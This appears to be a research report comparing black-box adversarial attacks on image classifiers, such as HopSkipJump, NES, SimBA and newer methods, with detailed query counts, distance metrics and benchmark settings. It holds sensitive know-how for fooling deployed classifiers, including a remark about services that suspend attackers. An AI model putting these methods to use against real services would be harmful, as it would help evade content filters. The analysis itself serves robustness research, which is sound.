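HopSkipJump and NES need similar numbers of queries for untargeted attacks, even when NES is given every score. HopSkipJump had a median L∞ distance of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and would fall below 0.05 after about 1,200. The second independent run of NES needed a median of 900 queries at that limit. But NES failed on about a fifth of the images, and if the median covers only the successes, including the failures would raise it, perhaps above 1,200. The attacks were again tested on different classifiers, NES on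 the harder one, so neither has a clear lead.

Scores therefore seem to help NES most when the attacker wants one particular label. HopSkipJump must then start from an unrelated photograph and move toward the original image, a much longer distance than in an untargeted attack. The ranking also depends on the distance measure. In targeted attacks, HopSkipJump reached an L2 distance of 10.95 after 20,000 queries, slightly below NES's final average of 11.39 in the SimBA paper.

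### BlackboxBench: the same code and limits for all three

BlackboxBench, revised in May 2025, removes many of these differences. Zheng and colleagues implemented 16 score-based attacks, including SimBA and NES, and 13 decision-based attacks, including HopSkipJump. The code splits each attack into four parts: choosing a starting image, querying the classifier, calculating the next change and deciding whether to accept it. This reduces the risk that one attack looks better only because its code handles images or counts queries differently.

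On ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues used 1,000 images, one from each class, and the following limits:

| Goal | L∞ limit | L2 limit | Query budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.03 | 3 | 10,000 |
| Targeted | 0.03 | 3 | 100,000 |

The larger budget was necessary because most targeted attacks would not have fooled the classifier on even one image with 10,000 queries. The target for each image is the label in the middle of the classifier's ranking, which avoids the easiest and hardest choices. The results include the success rate, along with the average and median number of queries over the successful attacks.

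Because the attacks have different stopping rules, the benchmark applies the same distance limit to all three. HopSkipJump counts as successful only when its perturbation falls within that limit. The L2 limit is strict by 2019 standards. Both versions of SimBA exceeded it on average in their original untargeted tests, so many of those successes would count as failures here. The original query counts therefore don't predict how SimBA will do in the benchmark.

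*RobustBlack* (2024) describes BlackboxBench as the most recent and complete benchmark of black-box attacks, but criticises it for leaving out how attacks interact with the best defences. The BlackboxBench paper presents its comparisons mostly as graphs. SCLBD, the laboratory in Shenzhen that built the benchmark, maintains a public leaderboard with results for undefended and defended classifiers.

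### The settings behind the names

Shared code does not guarantee that each attack runs as its inventors intended. Zheng and colleagues say they use the original paper's settings whenever these are available, and they do for HopSkipJump, which starts with 100 probes and shortens its steps by halving them. SimBA starts with 28 frequencies on each axis and adds seven at a time, as SimBA-DCT does on ImageNet, so the benchmark's "SimBA" appears to be the cosine version. The published settings omit SimBA's step size, which strongly affects the number of queries.

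The NES settings are further from the original. The benchmark sets both the noise and the step size to 2.55 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale. The step size matches the 2018 experiment, but the noise is ten times as strong. The benchmark also uses 15 random directions for each estimate instead of 25.

By contrast, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) kept the original noise level but used 100 directions, each tested with both signs, so each estimate took 200 queries. If BlackboxBench also tests each direction twice, each of its estimates takes 30 queries, compared with 50 in the 2018 experiment.

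The effect of this choice can be estimated from the linear calculation described earlier, in which a signed step based on k pairs advances η√(2k/π) along the gradient. Each step costs 2k queries, so the number of queries needed to advance a distance A is

2k × A / (η√(2k/π)) = (A/η) × √(2πk)

The number of queries NES needs grows with √k, where k is the number of pairs. Using 100 pairs instead of 25 doubles the number of queries, and using 15 reduces it by about 23%. This calculation ignores clipping at the distance limit, which matters more when the steps are noisy, so the real differences may be smaller. Even so, NES's query count can differ by a factor of two between benchmarks because of the number of pairs alone.

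### What BlackboxBench found

NES did poorly compared with the other score-based attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with L∞ limits from 1/255 to 32/255. At the largest limit, NES succeeded on 79% of images, while every other attack in the test succeeded on all of them.

That 79% is close to the 78% and 80% success rates in the two independent runs on Inception v3, where the L∞ limit was only 0.05. Those runs used a budget of 10,000 queries, which is also the standard for untargeted attacks in BlackboxBench. Most of the remaining failures may therefore come from running out of queries, since the attack did no better with a limit more than twice as large. The two classifiers and the NES settings differ, so this conclusion is tentative.

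In untargeted attacks under the L∞ limit, Zheng and colleagues found that label-only attacks that estimate a gradient, as HopSkipJump does, generally needed more queries than those that search at random. When they plotted the number of queries for each image, the two groups formed distinct bands. Suya and colleagues also found that gradient-free search does better within a fixed L∞ limit. Later methods have overtaken all three attacks in their benchmark categories.

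The choice of images has little effect on the ranking if there are enough of them. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 images and found almost the same success rates and query counts each time. Results for individual images varied widely, and for some images every attack failed or needed very many queries. The original HopSkipJump results come from only 100 images, so their sampling error should be about three times as large as it would be with 1,000. Taking those images from just ten classes may increase the error further.

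### Newer classifiers take more queries

The original ImageNet experiments mainly used ResNet-50 and Inception v3. BlackboxBench adds two newer classifiers: ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Zheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.03 and measured how hard each classifier was to fool by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. For most attacks, both newer classifiers were harder to fool than two older networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception v3 was sometimes as hard to fool as the newer ones.

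This measure probably understates the difference. For the second independent run of NES, it would give 1,660/0.803, or about 2,070 queries per success, but the figure is about 4,100 when the queries spent on failed attacks are included. Dividing by the success rate adds too few queries for each failed attack, which uses the whole query budget. The measure therefore makes classifiers on which most attacks fail look less resistant than they are.

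Zheng and colleagues suggest that newer classifiers have smoother and less fragmented decision boundaries, so an image is less likely to have a region with a wrong label nearby. Their plots of the boundaries around three random images illustrate this idea but don't establish it. Whatever the cause, SimBA's median of 944 queries on ResNet-50 probably underestimates the number it would need on a ConvNeXt or a vision transformer. The ranking of the three attacks need not change, since most attacks need more queries against a harder classifier.

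### Costs that a query count leaves out

Queries need not all cost the same, because a service might, for example, suspend an attacker whose submissions it keeps flagging as prohibited.

Attacks with similar query counts can also differ in computing time. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) compares HopSkipJump with a new label-only attack called DACES. HopSkipJump was the only attack in the comparison that ran on an ordinary processor, and it took an average of 4,743 seconds. DACES took about 25 seconds in its normal version, but 4,332 seconds on the same kind of hardware as HopSkipJump. Most of HopSkipJump's apparent slowness therefore comes from the hardware and the way it was programmed, so its time is weak evidence about its search method.

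## How far does the ranking depend on the distance metric?

The distance metric matters most for SimBA and the NES attack. When SimBA changes single pixels, it needs fewer queries than NES under an L2 limit, but probably more under an L∞ limit. When it adds cosine patterns instead, it probably needs fewer queries than NES under either limit. The metric matters less for HopSkipJump because it has a version for each distance.

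These differences come from how each attack changes the image. The signed steps of NES use an L∞ limit efficiently, while SimBA's steps keep the L2 distance small and, in the pixel basis, also keep the L0 distance small.

### One perturbation, three distances

Suppose that a perturbation changes k of an image's d values, and that the largest change is c. Its squared L2 distance is a sum of k squares. One of them equals c² and none is larger, so

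c ≤ L2 distance ≤ c√k ≤ c√d

For an ImageNet image with d = 150,528, √d is about 388. The L2 distance can therefore be anything from 1 to 388 times the L∞ distance, depending on how evenly the attack spreads its changes.

SimBA's untargeted pixel attacks used steps of 0.2 and ended at an average L2 distance of 3.98. That corresponds to (3.98/0.2)² = 396 changed values, or 0.26% of the image. Each step is four times the L∞ limit of 0.05 in the NES experiments, so a single step breaks that limit. Conversely, a perturbation that changes every value by 0.05 stays within the L∞ limit but has an L2 distance of 0.05 × 388 = 19.4, where 388 is the square root of the number of values in the image. That is nearly four times an L2 limit of 5.

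This comparison is valid only if SimBA's step is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the NES limit, and some later measurements indicate that it is. *EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) compares SimBA, run on CIFAR-10 with a step of 0.2, with a new attack that replaces values with random ones from the full brightness range. The new attack changed 17.67 values on average, at an average L2 distance of 1.82, or about 0.43 per changed value. On a 0-to-1 scale, random replacement typically changes a value by 0.29 to 0.58, depending on the starting value, so the distances appear to be on that scale. SimBA's changes in the same test were about 0.17 each, slightly under the full step.

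The table applies both limits to typical results from earlier sections.

| Perturbation | Values changed | L2 distance | Largest change | L∞ limit of 0.05 | L2 limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, pixels (average) | About 396 | 3.98 | 0.20 | Fails | Passes |
| SimBA-DCT (average) | Nearly all | 3.06 | About 0.035 (estimate) | Probably passes | Passes |
| NES, using the whole limit | All | 19.4 | 0.05 | Passes | Fails |
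| NES, untargeted (average in the SimBA paper) | Most | 8.27 | At most 0.05 | Passes | Fails |
| HopSkipJump, L2 version, 5,000 queries (median) | Nearly all | 2.30 | About 0.027 (estimate) | Probably passes | Passes |

Both estimates assume that the changes follow a bell curve, so the largest of 150,528 changes is about 4.5 times the typical one. For SimBA-DCT, the typical change is 3.06/388 = 0.0079, so the estimated maximum is about 0.035. The true maximum may be higher near the corners of the image, where the peaks of the cosine patterns coincide.

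NES usually ends well below 19.4 because its steps are mostly noise. A value that moves at random in steps of 0.01 and cannot pass the limits is equally likely to end at any of the 11 positions from −0.05 to +0.05. If every value in the image changed this way, the L2 distance would be 12.3, close to the 11.39 that Guo and colleagues report for targeted NES attacks. This noise does not put NES at a disadvantage under an L∞ limit, but it accounts for nearly all of its L2 distance.

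### Running an attack under the other limit

An attacker could make pixel SimBA obey an L∞ limit of 0.05 by using steps of 0.05. The score falls roughly in proportion to the step size, so with steps a quarter as large, the attack would need about four times as many. The average attack would change about 1,600 values and take about 6,700 queries, with an L2 distance of only 2.0. The earlier estimate for NES under the same limit was about 4,100 queries per success, against a classifier that is probably harder to fool. Pixel SimBA would therefore no longer need fewer queries than NES, although this estimate extrapolates from a single step size.

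SimBA-DCT would probably keep its lead, because its average of 1,283 queries already produces images that mostly seem to fit within 0.05.

NES needs a bigger change to work under an L2 limit. A single signed step at the default setting would exceed a limit of 3, so the attacker would have to drop the signs and take short steps along the estimated gradient.

Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks in BlackboxBench under both its L∞ limit and its L2 limit, including attacks designed for only one of the two distances. A weak result for one of those attacks may come from the adaptation rather than the search method. The two limits also allow different amounts of movement along the gradient. If the score is linear and its gradient has length 1, the best perturbation within an L2 limit of 3 moves the image 3 along the gradient. If the gradient's components are also normally distributed, the best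 perturbation within an L∞ limit of 0.03 moves it about 0.8 × 0.03 × 388 = 9.3, where 388 is the square root of the number of input values. That is about three times as far, so an attack's success rates under the two limits are not comparable.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, tested SimBA and NES under the same L∞ limit, applied to a compressed code for the image rather than to its pixels. They adapted both attacks to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that builds a picture from such a code by removing noise step by step. The attacker altered the code during the last five steps and queried the classifier with the decoded picture. Each round of the attack could change any number in the code by at most 0.1, and each attack was limited to 360 queries per image.

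On average, the eleven classifiers labelled 89.4% of the original images correctly. SimBA reduced this to 79.6% and NES to 24.2%. Doubling the queries lowered these figures to 70.8% and 12.6%. SimBA changed one number in the code at a time, as it does with single pixels. Chen and colleagues conclude that changing all the numbers at once works better with so few queries. The small query budget probably hurt SimBA in addition to the limit, since its median untargeted attack on ImageNet pixels took 944 queries.

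In the HopSkipJump experiments on ImageNet, the ranking of the two older label-only attacks reverses more clearly when the distance metric changes. After 5,000 queries in the untargeted test, Opt Attack produced images closer to the originals in L2 distance, but the Boundary Attack produced closer ones in L∞ distance.

The ranking of HopSkipJump's two versions also seems to depend on the metric. After 20,000 queries, the L2 version had a median L2 distance of 0.84. If its pixel changes followed a bell curve, the largest would be about 0.010. The L∞ version had a smaller median L∞ distance, 0.007, but its L2 distance could be as high as 2.7 (0.007 times 388, the square root of the number of pixel values).

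### Why the choice of limit can reverse a ranking

A median distance describes only the middle of the results. To show the full distribution, researchers fix the number of queries and plot the share of images on which the attack succeeds within each distance. The median is the distance at which this curve reaches 50%.

Suppose two attacks each spend 5,000 queries on the same ten images. Attack A reaches distances of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 on five images, but ends between 6 and 10 on the other five. If the smallest of those larger distances is 6.0, its median is 3.6. Attack B ends between 2.6 and 4.0 on every image, with a lower median of 3.1.

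| L2 limit | Attack A's successes | Attack B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Attack B has the better median, but with a limit of 2 it would appear never to work. With a limit of 4, it would appear twice as good as Attack A.

A single run of HopSkipJump provides the whole curve, because the attack keeps reducing the distance until the query budget runs out. Its median L2 distance of 2.30 after 5,000 queries means at least half the attacks would succeed under a limit of 3. The NES attack needs a separate run for each limit, because the limit restricts how the attack can change the image. SimBA's curve depends on its step size, so a researcher would have to try several step sizes.

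Zheng and colleagues produced such a curve for score-based attacks by testing L∞ limits from 1/255 to 32/255. At the tightest limit, no attack succeeded on more than 31% of images, and at the loosest, every attack except NES reached 100%. Results at the two extremes therefore do little to distinguish the attacks other than NES, and most of the useful comparison comes from the limits in between.

The curve also affects how much a surrogate model seems to help. Zheng and colleagues write that four attacks that use surrogates outperform the rest at every limit. But at 1/255 they report a 31% success rate for both the best of the four and the Square Attack, which uses no surrogate.

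The benchmark leaves label-only attacks out of this test on the grounds that they have no fixed limit to search within. The final distances would have been enough to draw the curves, as Chen, Jordan and Wainwright did for HopSkipJump. Instead, the benchmark plots the mean squared error of these attacks against the number of queries. This error is the squared L2 distance divided by d, but the attacks in the plot were trying to minimise L∞.

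Perturbations with the same L∞ distance can differ greatly in mean squared error. If one perturbation moves every value by 0.03 and another moves one value in a hundred by 0.03, the first has 100 times the mean squared error of the second. The L∞ version of HopSkipJump is likely to look worse than it should on a plot of mean squared error, because its clipping reduces only the largest changes.

### EvoBA and the number of changed values

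L0 distance is the natural measure when an attacker can alter only a small part of a scene. Ilie and colleagues give the examples of graffiti on a stop sign and specially made eyeglass frames. They designed EvoBA to change as few values as possible, using scores but no gradient estimate:

1. Pick one pixel of the current image at random.
2. Make several copies of the image, and give that pixel three new random colour values in each copy.
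3. Query the copies, and stop if one has a wrong label.
4. Otherwise, keep the copy with the lowest score for the correct label and return to line 1.

With more copies per round, EvoBA changes fewer values but uses more queries. On ImageNet, it changed 247 values in 1,242 queries with 15 copies, and 211 values in 1,413 queries with 20. Extra copies add queries at each pixel but give a better choice there, so the attack needs fewer pixels.

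| Images | Attack | Values changed | L2 distance | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EvoBA (30 copies) | 17.67 | 1.82 | 179 | 100% |
| | SimBA, pixels | 99.46 | 1.73 | 207 | 100% |
| ImageNet | EvoBA (15 copies) | 247 | 6.09 | 1,242 | 100% |
| | SimBA, pixels | At least 396 (estimate) | 3.98 | 1,665 | 98.6% |

All the figures are averages. On CIFAR-10, Ilie and colleagues ran both attacks against the same classifier, using 2,000 images for EvoBA and 50 for SimBA. On ImageNet, they ran EvoBA on 50 images and took SimBA's results from the original paper, which doesn't report L0. The estimate of 396 is calculated from the average L2 distance. It is a minimum because images with above-average distances raise the average number of changed values more than images with below-average distances lower it.

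EvoBA achieves the lower L0 distance and SimBA the lower L2 distance, as their designs would suggest. If the score falls in proportion to the size of each change, then k changes of size s lower it in proportion to k × s. Achieving the same drop with half as many changes requires doubling the size of each, which doubles the L∞ distance and multiplies the L2 distance by √2. For this reason, Ilie and colleagues decline to compare EvoBA directly with DeepSearch, an L∞ attack, and describe the L0 and L∞ objectives as partly contradictory.

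However, larger steps explain only part of EvoBA's lead. On CIFAR-10, the product of k and s is 17.67 × 0.43 = 7.7 for EvoBA and 99.46 × 0.17 = 17 for SimBA. If SimBA made changes as large as EvoBA's, it would still need to alter about 40 values. The remaining difference probably comes from EvoBA testing 30 colours for each pixel and keeping the best.

By the same calculation, SimBA would then need about 80 queries, fewer than half of EvoBA's 179. EvoBA's lead in query count therefore depends on SimBA's step size, which Guo and colleagues chose to keep the L2 distance small. The estimate doesn't account for pixels already close to black or white, which can't move that far in one direction.

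Ilie and colleagues also compared the attacks on MNIST, but their SimBA figures for that dataset are inconsistent. The researchers report 48.16 changed values and an L2 distance of 2.37, yet 48 changes of at most 0.2 can't produce an average distance above 1.39. The CIFAR-10 comparison is more reliable.

### Whether the distances match what people see

None of the three distances depends on where in the image the changes are. SimBA's 396 changed values might be scattered across a photograph as faint coloured specks. If the same changes were gathered into a block of 11 × 12 pixels, with all three colour values changed in each pixel, every distance would stay the same, but a person would be much more likely to notice them.

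The distances can also be too strict. Raising every value in an image by 0.02, or about five steps on the 0-to-255 scale, makes the picture only very slightly brighter, but the L2 distance is 7.8, which would fail a limit of 5.

Perceptual metrics try to measure visible differences more directly. SSIM compares local structure in two images and gives a higher number when they are more alike. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images, and a lower number means a closer match. Chen and colleagues calculated both for their diffusion-based attacks, including a version of HopSkipJump that searches the same compressed code. They also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. It converts to an approximate L2 distance:

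L2 distance = √d × 10^(−PSNR/20)

| Attack on the compressed code (360 queries) | L2 distance (converted) | SSIM | LPIPS | ResNet-50 accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 23 | 0.721 | 0.077 | 83.1% |
| NES | 27 | 0.682 | 0.109 | 22.4% |
| Square Attack | 28 | 0.693 | 0.109 | 38.3% |
| HopSkipJump | 34 | 0.610 | 0.212 | 37.9% |

The first three columns of results are averages over eleven classifiers. Every attack far exceeds an L2 limit of 5, and the typical change to a pixel value, at least 0.06, is larger than the NES attack's L∞ limit. Yet Chen and colleagues judge that the images from their score-based attacks largely keep the object, its pose and the background, and that most of the changes are in fine texture. Much of the distance probably comes from rebuilding the picture with the image generator, since even SimBA's images, which rarely fooled the classifier, have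 an L2 distance of 23.

SimBA, NES and HopSkipJump have the same order in all three columns, so switching to a perceptual metric would not change their ranking in this test. But NES beats the Square Attack on L2 distance, loses to it on SSIM and ties with it on LPIPS, so a researcher who replaced L2 with a perceptual metric would still have to choose between SSIM and LPIPS.

SimBA's first place on image quality also means little, because the averages include images on which an attack failed, and an attack that left every image unchanged would score even better. A fair test would compare attacks at similar success rates, as it would for any other distance metric.

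Some metrics measure how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs, without comparing it to the original. On one of these, NIQE, where lower is better, the original photographs scored 5.64 and the images from an attack introduced in *Prior Convictions* scored 4.90. The attack is unlikely to have made the photographs more natural, so NIQE is probably unreliable for judging small differences.

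All of these figures are calculated, and Chen and colleagues did not ask people to compare the images. They judged what the images preserve by inspecting examples themselves. Ilie and colleagues likewise rely on a few examples when they call EvoBA's changes almost imperceptible. SSIM and LPIPS reflect how images look better than L2 does, but these experiments don't show whether a person would notice one attack's changes sooner than another's.

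Minimising distance can also make an attack less effective once its images are saved. When Chen and colleagues raised HopSkipJump's budget from 360 to 7,200 queries, its images became closer to the originals, but ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.2%. HopSkipJump leaves its images on the decision boundary, and many returned to the correct label when they were saved with whole-number brightness values. The same could happen to pixel-based HopSkipJump, whose median perturbation after 20,000 queries changes a typical brightness value by only about half a whole-number step. A distance measured before saving could therefore belong to an image that no longer fools the classifier after saving.

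### Why researchers still use L0, L2 and L∞

Ilie and colleagues concede that it is hard to quantify how similar two images look to a person, but report a general consensus on using these three distances as approximations. The main reason to keep them is that they are exact. Two laboratories with the same pair of images will calculate the same L2 distance, whereas their LPIPS scores depend on which neural network they use to compare the images.

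L2 and L∞ distances are also easy to use inside the attack. NES enforces its L∞ limit by clipping each value separately, which takes almost no computation, while enforcing an LPIPS limit would mean running another neural network at every step. SimBA's guarantee that T steps of size ε stay within a distance of ε√T depends on the geometry of L2 and has no obvious equivalent for a perceptual metric.

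Some defences are also designed for a particular limit. BlackboxBench includes three ImageNet classifiers, each trained to resist perturbations within a different limit: an L2 distance of 3, an L∞ distance of 8/255 or an L∞ distance of 1/255. The direct way to test such a classifier is to attack it within the limit it was trained for, whether or not a person could see the changes.

Ilie and colleagues recommend testing a classifier with one attack for each distance, using EvoBA for L0, SimBA for L2 and DeepSearch for L∞. A simpler way to improve comparisons between attacks would be to report all three distances for every finished image. This needs no further queries, and it would have replaced most of the conversions and estimates in this section with measurements.

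## Which changes to the search have cut the query count?

The largest savings in queries since 2019 have come from searching fewer directions or starting from a better one. Headline figures often overstate the savings from changes to the search procedure itself, because many newer attacks also narrow the search. Attacks that use a surrogate model often need even fewer queries, but they start with more knowledge.

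### Square patches instead of single pixels

Like SimBA, the Square Attack of 2020 tries random changes and keeps those that improve the scores, but it changes a whole square of the image at once. In the L∞ version, every value starts at the top or bottom of its permitted range. The attacker sets each colour inside a randomly chosen square to the top or bottom of the range, and keeps the result if the margin improves. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. Each try takes one query. A later square can also undo an earlier mistake, which SimBA can't do.

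A linear calculation shows why patches suit an L∞ limit. Suppose the slope of the score with respect to each pixel value has a typical size s and a random sign. Moving n values from one end of the allowed range to the other changes the score by about 2εs√n, so a 20 × 20 square in one colour has about 20 times the effect of a single value, without increasing the L∞ distance. Under an L2 limit this advantage disappears, because the perturbation also becomes √n times as long.

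If neighbouring slopes had the same sign, the effect would be up to 400 times as large. But *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that among the steepest 2% of slopes, runs of the same sign average about one value in length in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. A patch therefore can't match the steepest slopes and probably works by adding up many weaker ones.

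In tests described earlier, the Square Attack succeeded more often than NES at BlackboxBench's loosest L∞ limit, and far more often than SimBA on compressed image codes. The comparison with SimBA is only weak evidence that the patches help, because neighbouring numbers in a code may not behave like neighbouring pixels.

### A search distribution that learns its shape

The NES attack draws its noise equally in all directions. Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, compared a form of NES with two other ways of drawing random changes. The simplest, (1+1)-ES, makes one random variation of the current perturbation and keeps the better of the two. CMA-ES draws a group of perturbations from a bell curve, then reshapes the curve so that later draws favour combinations of changes similar to those that worked best.

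To learn this shape, CMA-ES has to track how every pair of values varies together. A full ImageNet image has about 11 billion pairs. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran all three searches on a 32 × 32 grid and enlarged the result to cover the image, which left 4.7 million pairs. The table gives their untargeted results on ResNet-50, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries.

| Search | Success rate | Mean queries, including failures | Mean queries per success | Median queries |
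|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES | 70.7% | 2,994 | 89 | 17 |
| NES | 89.8% | 1,496 | 533 | 19 |
| CMA-ES | 99.9% | 294 | 281 | 21 |

CMA-ES needed about a fifth as many queries as NES on average, but the medians were almost equal. Each of the three searches fooled the classifier on half of the images within about 20 queries, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that random noise is often enough at this limit. Their starting noise is strong. It is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation 20 times the limit, so clipping immediately puts about 96% of the values at the limit. Enlarging the grid then turns this noise into coarse coloured blocks.

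The coarse grid probably accounts for much of the saving on easy images. On Inception v3, this form of NES took a median of 71 queries, compared with 900 for the independent run described earlier, which had the same limit and budget but no grid.

CMA-ES has the largest advantage over NES on harder tasks. With an L∞ limit of 0.01, CMA-ES succeeded on 83.5% of images and NES on 35.7%. In targeted attacks, CMA-ES succeeded on 77.1% and NES on 4.2%. The targeted result understates how well the 2018 NES attack works, because Qiu and colleagues' version of NES tries one random perturbation at a time instead of averaging over 50 queries. The 2018 attack took a median of 11,550 queries, so it would have reached its target on almost half the images within 10,000 queries.

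A fairer comparison is between that median and the 4,876 queries CMA-ES took. The ratio is 2.4, if Qiu and colleagues again used a limit of 0.05, though their smaller images and different classifier may explain part of the difference. They suggest that CMA-ES does better because it works with a group of perturbations. But it also learns the shape of its distribution, and their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

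### Geometry in place of gradient estimates

HopSkipJump uses most of its queries on probes, and the image gets no closer to the original while the attacker collects them. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer plot distance against queries up to 5,000. HopSkipJump's curve is a staircase, with long flat stretches during the probes and sudden drops between them. The steps remain even in the average over 350 images, because HopSkipJump schedules its probes the same way for every image.

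Maho and colleagues argue that using fewer queries for each gradient estimate makes each improvement smaller but more frequent, with little effect on overall speed. The flat-boundary model described earlier gives the same result, since the distance depends on the total number of probes, not on how the attacker groups them. SurFree therefore makes no gradient estimates and tries one random direction at a time.

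The attacker takes the current boundary image, at distance D from the original, and a random direction at right angles to the line between them. Together they define a flat slice through the space of images. If the boundary crosses this slice in a straight line, the closest boundary image in the slice lies at the foot of the perpendicular from the original. By Thales's theorem, this point is always on the circle whose diameter joins the original to the current image, so the attacker has to search only along that circle:

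1. Try a few angles on either side of the current image.
2. If none gives a wrong label, discard the direction and draw another.
3. Otherwise, use a short binary search to find the largest angle θ that keeps the wrong label.

The new distance is D cos θ, where D is the previous distance. An angle θ of 10 degrees shortens the perturbation by 1.5%, and an angle of 30 degrees shortens it by 13%.

In tests on ResNet-18, SurFree did much better than HopSkipJump at small query budgets. After 1,000 queries, it reached an L2 distance of 10 or less on 57% of images, compared with 23% for HopSkipJump. After 2,000, the figures were 73% and 40%. By 10,000 queries, the gap in mean distance had narrowed, with SurFree at 2.72 and HopSkipJump at 3.48.

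Geometry alone doesn't seem to explain SurFree's lead over HopSkipJump. In the flat-boundary model, where h is the distance from the original image to the boundary, each of SurFree's random directions adds 1/(dh²) to 1/D² on average, and each HopSkipJump probe adds about 0.64/(dh²). A probe takes one query, while a SurFree direction usually takes several, so HopSkipJump should be faster if both attacks search all d directions.

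In this test, SurFree searched only patterns from the lower half of the frequencies in small blocks of the image, while HopSkipJump worked on raw pixels. When Maho and colleagues ran SurFree on raw pixels too, its mean distance after 1,000 queries rose from 10.22 to 17.20, so restricting the patterns accounts for a large part of SurFree's gain over HopSkipJump. The rest may come from SurFree's faster start, since HopSkipJump needs more than 100 queries before its first step.

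QEBA, which is HopSkipJump with its probes restricted to a small set of patterns, supports this explanation. Its curve still has flat stretches, but QEBA overtook SurFree at about 3,750 queries and reached a mean distance of 2.09 after 10,000.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* reports a run of SurFree that it classifies as using no such restriction. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, SurFree's mean L2 distance was lower than HopSkipJump's after 2,000 queries, level with it after 4,000, and higher after 10,000 (13.82 against 11.65).

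### Searching along rays from the original image

A label-only attacker can also search for the direction from the original image that reaches a wrong label in the shortest distance. For each direction θ, the attacker can use a binary search to measure f(θ), the distance to the nearest wrong label along that ray. Opt Attack, one of the methods HopSkipJump was originally compared with, already worked this way.

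RayS, an untargeted L∞ attack from 2020, considers only rays on which every pixel value changes by the same amount, up or down. It starts with all values going up, then tries reversing the direction for half of them, then a quarter, and so on in smaller blocks, keeping a reversal only if it shortens the distance to the decision boundary. SimBA also tries changes and keeps the ones that help, but it judges them by the model's score instead of the distance to the boundary.

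*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* introduces a successor called DPAttack and compares it with RayS and HopSkipJump on 200 ImageNet images. Against ResNet-50, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 20.5% of images, RayS on 89.5% and DPAttack on 97.5%.

HopSkipJump's success rate is suspiciously low. It was 20.0% with 300 queries and only 21.0% with 5,000, although the attack should keep improving with more queries. In the original experiments on ResNet-50, its median L∞ distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so at least half of the attacks should have come within the distance limit. The baseline probably used unsuitable settings or minimized a different distance measure.

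A fairer comparison uses the earlier estimate that HopSkipJump's median attack meets this limit after about 1,200 queries. RayS succeeded on all 200 images within 5,000 queries, and its median of 263 is a little over a fifth of that estimate. DPAttack's median of 39 is about a thirtieth of it.

DPAttack starts much closer to the boundary than RayS does. RayS's first direction only brightens the picture, and the median L∞ distance to the boundary along it is 0.533. DPAttack measures how strongly each frequency varies across the photograph, draws noise in the same proportions and keeps only the signs. This takes no queries, and the median distance along the resulting direction is 0.069, which is already close to the limit before the search begins.

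The frequency-based start helps only if the search preserves its pattern. DPAttack groups neighbouring values that have the same sign and reverses their signs together, while RayS and its successor ADBA divide the values into equal blocks that cut across the pattern. With 500 queries against a vision transformer, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images from either the uniform start or the frequency-based one. DPAttack's search also succeeded on 75.5% from the uniform start, but on 85.5% from the frequency-based one.

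Ray search is less effective for targeted attacks, because most rays never reach the target label. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that, on ImageNet with DenseNet-121, rays reached the target label 0.5% of the time when the direction came from a photograph of some other class, and 10.1% of the time when it came from a photograph of the target class. Even then, most rays missed because keeping only the signs discards the size of each change.

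GuidedRay generates varied directions from target-class photographs, tests each with one query, and passes the first that works to RayS's search. Yuan and colleagues report that GuidedRay had the highest success rate among six label-only attacks at every budget they tested, from 500 to 5,000 queries. They also found that RayS did not consistently beat existing attacks on targeted tasks, so its large savings apply mainly to untargeted ones.

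### Momentum and its convergence guarantee

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, from December 2025, applies momentum to the L2 version of ray search. Its attack, ARS-OPT, builds on Sign-OPT, which tests whether small turns of the ray bring the boundary closer. ARS-OPT keeps two directions: the current one, θ, and a second one, m, which accumulates past movement. At each iteration the attacker:

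1. looks ahead to a point between them, (1 − α)θ + αm, where α is between 0 and 1;
2. estimates the slope of f at that point from labels;
3. uses the estimate to update both θ and m.

In theory this converges much faster than Sign-OPT. After T iterations, the gap between f and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. At T = 100, these factors are 0.0001 and 0.046.

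The guarantee applies to an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that f is smooth and convex. Real decision boundaries can trap an attack in a local minimum, which convexity rules out. A separate calculation from the theorem shows that the guarantee doesn't cover even halving the gap in fewer than 2d queries, where d is the number of pixel values in the image. For an Inception-v4 image, that is about 536,000 queries. The experiments used at most 20,000, so the evidence for momentum has to come from measured results.

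The table gives mean L2 distances for 1,000 ImageNet images. Untargeted attacks had 10,000 queries and targeted attacks 20,000. Swin is a vision transformer.

| Attack | Fewer directions? | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | No | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| QEBA | Yes | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
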